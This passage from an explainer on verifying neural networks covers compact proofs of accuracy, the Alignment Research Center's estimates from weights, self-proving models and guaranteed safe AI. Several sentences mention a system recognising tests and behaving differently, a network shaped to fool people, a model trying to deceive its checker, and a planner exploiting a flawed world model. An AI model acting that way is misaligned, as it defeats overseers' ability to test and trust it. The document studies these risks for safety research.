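The first of the shorter proofs uses part of this explanation. Because the network averages the contributions of its input numbers, the proof can bound the network's results on all inputs by checking only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes that the numbers appear in the worst possible order. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, while brute force takes about four million times as many, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

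Still shorter proofs replace more of the checking with general facts about the weights, such as the way attention increases with the size of a number. The table shows the average guarantee for several of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. The networks are the same in every row, so any difference in the guarantee comes from the proof:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
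|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in the bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplify the path from the last number to the output, using a crude bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

A shorter proof needs a better explanation of the network, because anything the proof doesn't check case by case has to follow from the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, those with a more accurate explanation tended to give better guarantees.

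Every explanation left some small terms in the weights unexplained. These terms looked like noise, but a proof has to cover the worst possible way they could combine. Suppose there are 100 such terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, their total will usually be between −2 and 2. But if nothing is known about the signs, the proof must allow for a total of 10, which may be enough to change the answer. In a network with many parts, these allowances add up until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

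*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can also use the method to judge explanations of a network, by turning any proposed explanation into a program that computes a guarantee. The program gives a high guarantee with little computation if the explanation is good, and a poor guarantee if it only sounds plausible. The paper cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

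### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has given up certainty to avoid these worst-case allowances. Its researchers look for a way to estimate a network's average behavior from its weights, treating small effects as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. They compare this method with sampling, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to beat because, with N runs, the average squared error of the estimate is the variance of the output divided by N, however complicated the network is.

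The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this work. The conjecture is that for every type of network, some method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to be able to understand it.

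The potential gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of disaster is then one in 10^18. Estimating it directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but three million runs would be enough to estimate the three chances separately.

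According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, samples of a system's behaviour may also mislead, because a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. An estimate made from the weights doesn't assume that the system's behaviour in tests is typical.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's clearest success. The method works like bound propagation, but carries a description of a probability distribution through the layers instead of a range. For example, if the sum entering a single ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. One line of algebra shows this, while an estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers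 the sums no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks correlations between neurons and measures of how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve.

The researchers tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons in each layer. In networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output), its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a related class of networks, their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough.

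The new method also did well on rare events. The researchers compared it with 5,695 random runs, which needed a similar number of operations. For events with a chance below about 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many runs is worse than guessing zero. For events 100 times rarer than that, the new method's typical error was still less than 30% of the true chance. By the rule of three, establishing a limit that low would take about 1.7 million runs without a failure.

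However, random networks can't do anything useful, and training creates structure that the method doesn't take into account. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
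|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

The network should pick the smaller of two numbers, so its answer should switch exactly on the line where they are equal. The researchers showed from the weights that it switches slightly to one side of that line, because two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only in the thin wedge between that line and the one where its answer switches. The wedge covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate.

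This analysis goes through the network's regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far and others that leave one number out of that calculation. But most of the remaining neurons are densely connected, and the approximation errors add up. The Alignment Research Center would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, yet the network is tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters.

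The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve the problem by watching a network train and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher explains that the finished weights may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program's workings can be hidden so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In 2025, ARC made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights, but didn't solve even that case. In 2026, it announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods for random networks with eight hidden layers, where its own methods begin to fail.

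### Networks that prove each answer

For some tasks, a network can supply a proof with each answer, so nobody has to understand its weights. Suppose it has to find the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, and answers 18. It can add the numbers 4 and −5 as a proof, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

A simple checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that this equation is correct. Any number that divides both of them also divides the left-hand side, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

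Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum developed this idea in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024). A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a checker that the answer is correct, sometimes by replying to a series of random questions. For every input, the checker must have at most a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, whichever model gives it. The model must also give a correct answer and a proof that the checker accepts on most inputs of the kind it will be given. A model can learn to do this by imitating successful proofs or by receiving a reward whenever the checker accepts.

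The first part is a theorem about the checker, and it holds even for a model that tries to deceive the checker. The second part concerns the model's ability. No theorem guarantees it for a particular trained model, so researchers have to estimate that ability by testing, as they would for any other model.

The proof also comes with the answer, so a program can't use it to decide in advance whether to accept a task. For that, the program still depends on past results or on a stated confidence, which language models often set too high. A failed proof doesn't establish a limit either, because the model may have found the right answer without being able to prove it. Still, the method does provide a safe way to use an unreliable model. The delivery robot could refuse to follow any route without an accepted proof that the route avoids the stairs, and a bad model would then delay the robot but not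 send it down a stairwell. This works only for tasks with an exact specification and a practical way to check answers, which rules out most translation and advice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend proofs from a system's outputs to their effects on the world. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Their approach has three parts:

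- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

A separate program could check each action the network proposes and block any that lacks a proof, as with the robot's routes. The proof then doesn't have to be about the network's weights, which avoids the difficulties of verifying a large network. However, the result depends heavily on the world model.

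Critics object that nobody can model the world well enough. The robot's "proof" that it couldn't enter room 14 failed because its description left out a latch that might break. A city contains far more that a description could leave out, including people, who are harder to model than latches. A capable planner makes the problem worse, because it searches through many plans for one that the model rates as safe and effective. If the model rates some harmful plans as safe, the search may well find them.

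Supporters can reply that a proof needs limits on what might happen, not exact predictions. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. If nobody in the building moves faster than 3 metres per second, a person can cover at most 1.5 metres in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever someone is within 1.75 metres will therefore have stopped before anyone reaches it.

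But wider limits make the robot less useful. To allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, it would have to brake whenever someone was within 5.25 metres, and in a busy corridor it would hardly move. If the model allows for everything that could conceivably happen, it may be impossible to prove that any useful action is safe.

The system could also compare what happens with what the model allows. If someone approaches at 4 metres per second, that is evidence that the robot's model is wrong, and the robot can switch to a simpler and more cautious program. This helps when mistakes become visible before they do harm and the system can retreat to a safe state. A robot can usually do so by stopping, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

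Another reply, from a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, is that a network and its surroundings call for different standards of evidence. Training has shaped the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so its workings need close examination. Nothing has shaped nature this way, so ordinary observation is enough to learn about it. This is a fair reason to accept a world model based on data, but it only partly answers the objection. A planner that searches the model for weaknesses can find them even if they are accidental, and some people will deliberately behave in ways the data didn't include.

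The proposal is most convincing for narrow systems whose effects follow well-understood physics. For example, one set of problems in the 2026 verification competition involves checking whether a network's plans for a power grid could exceed the limits of the grid's lines and generators by more than a set amount. The objection is much stronger for an AI system that advises the public. Its effects depend on what millions of readers decide to do, and nobody has a formula that puts a useful limit on that.
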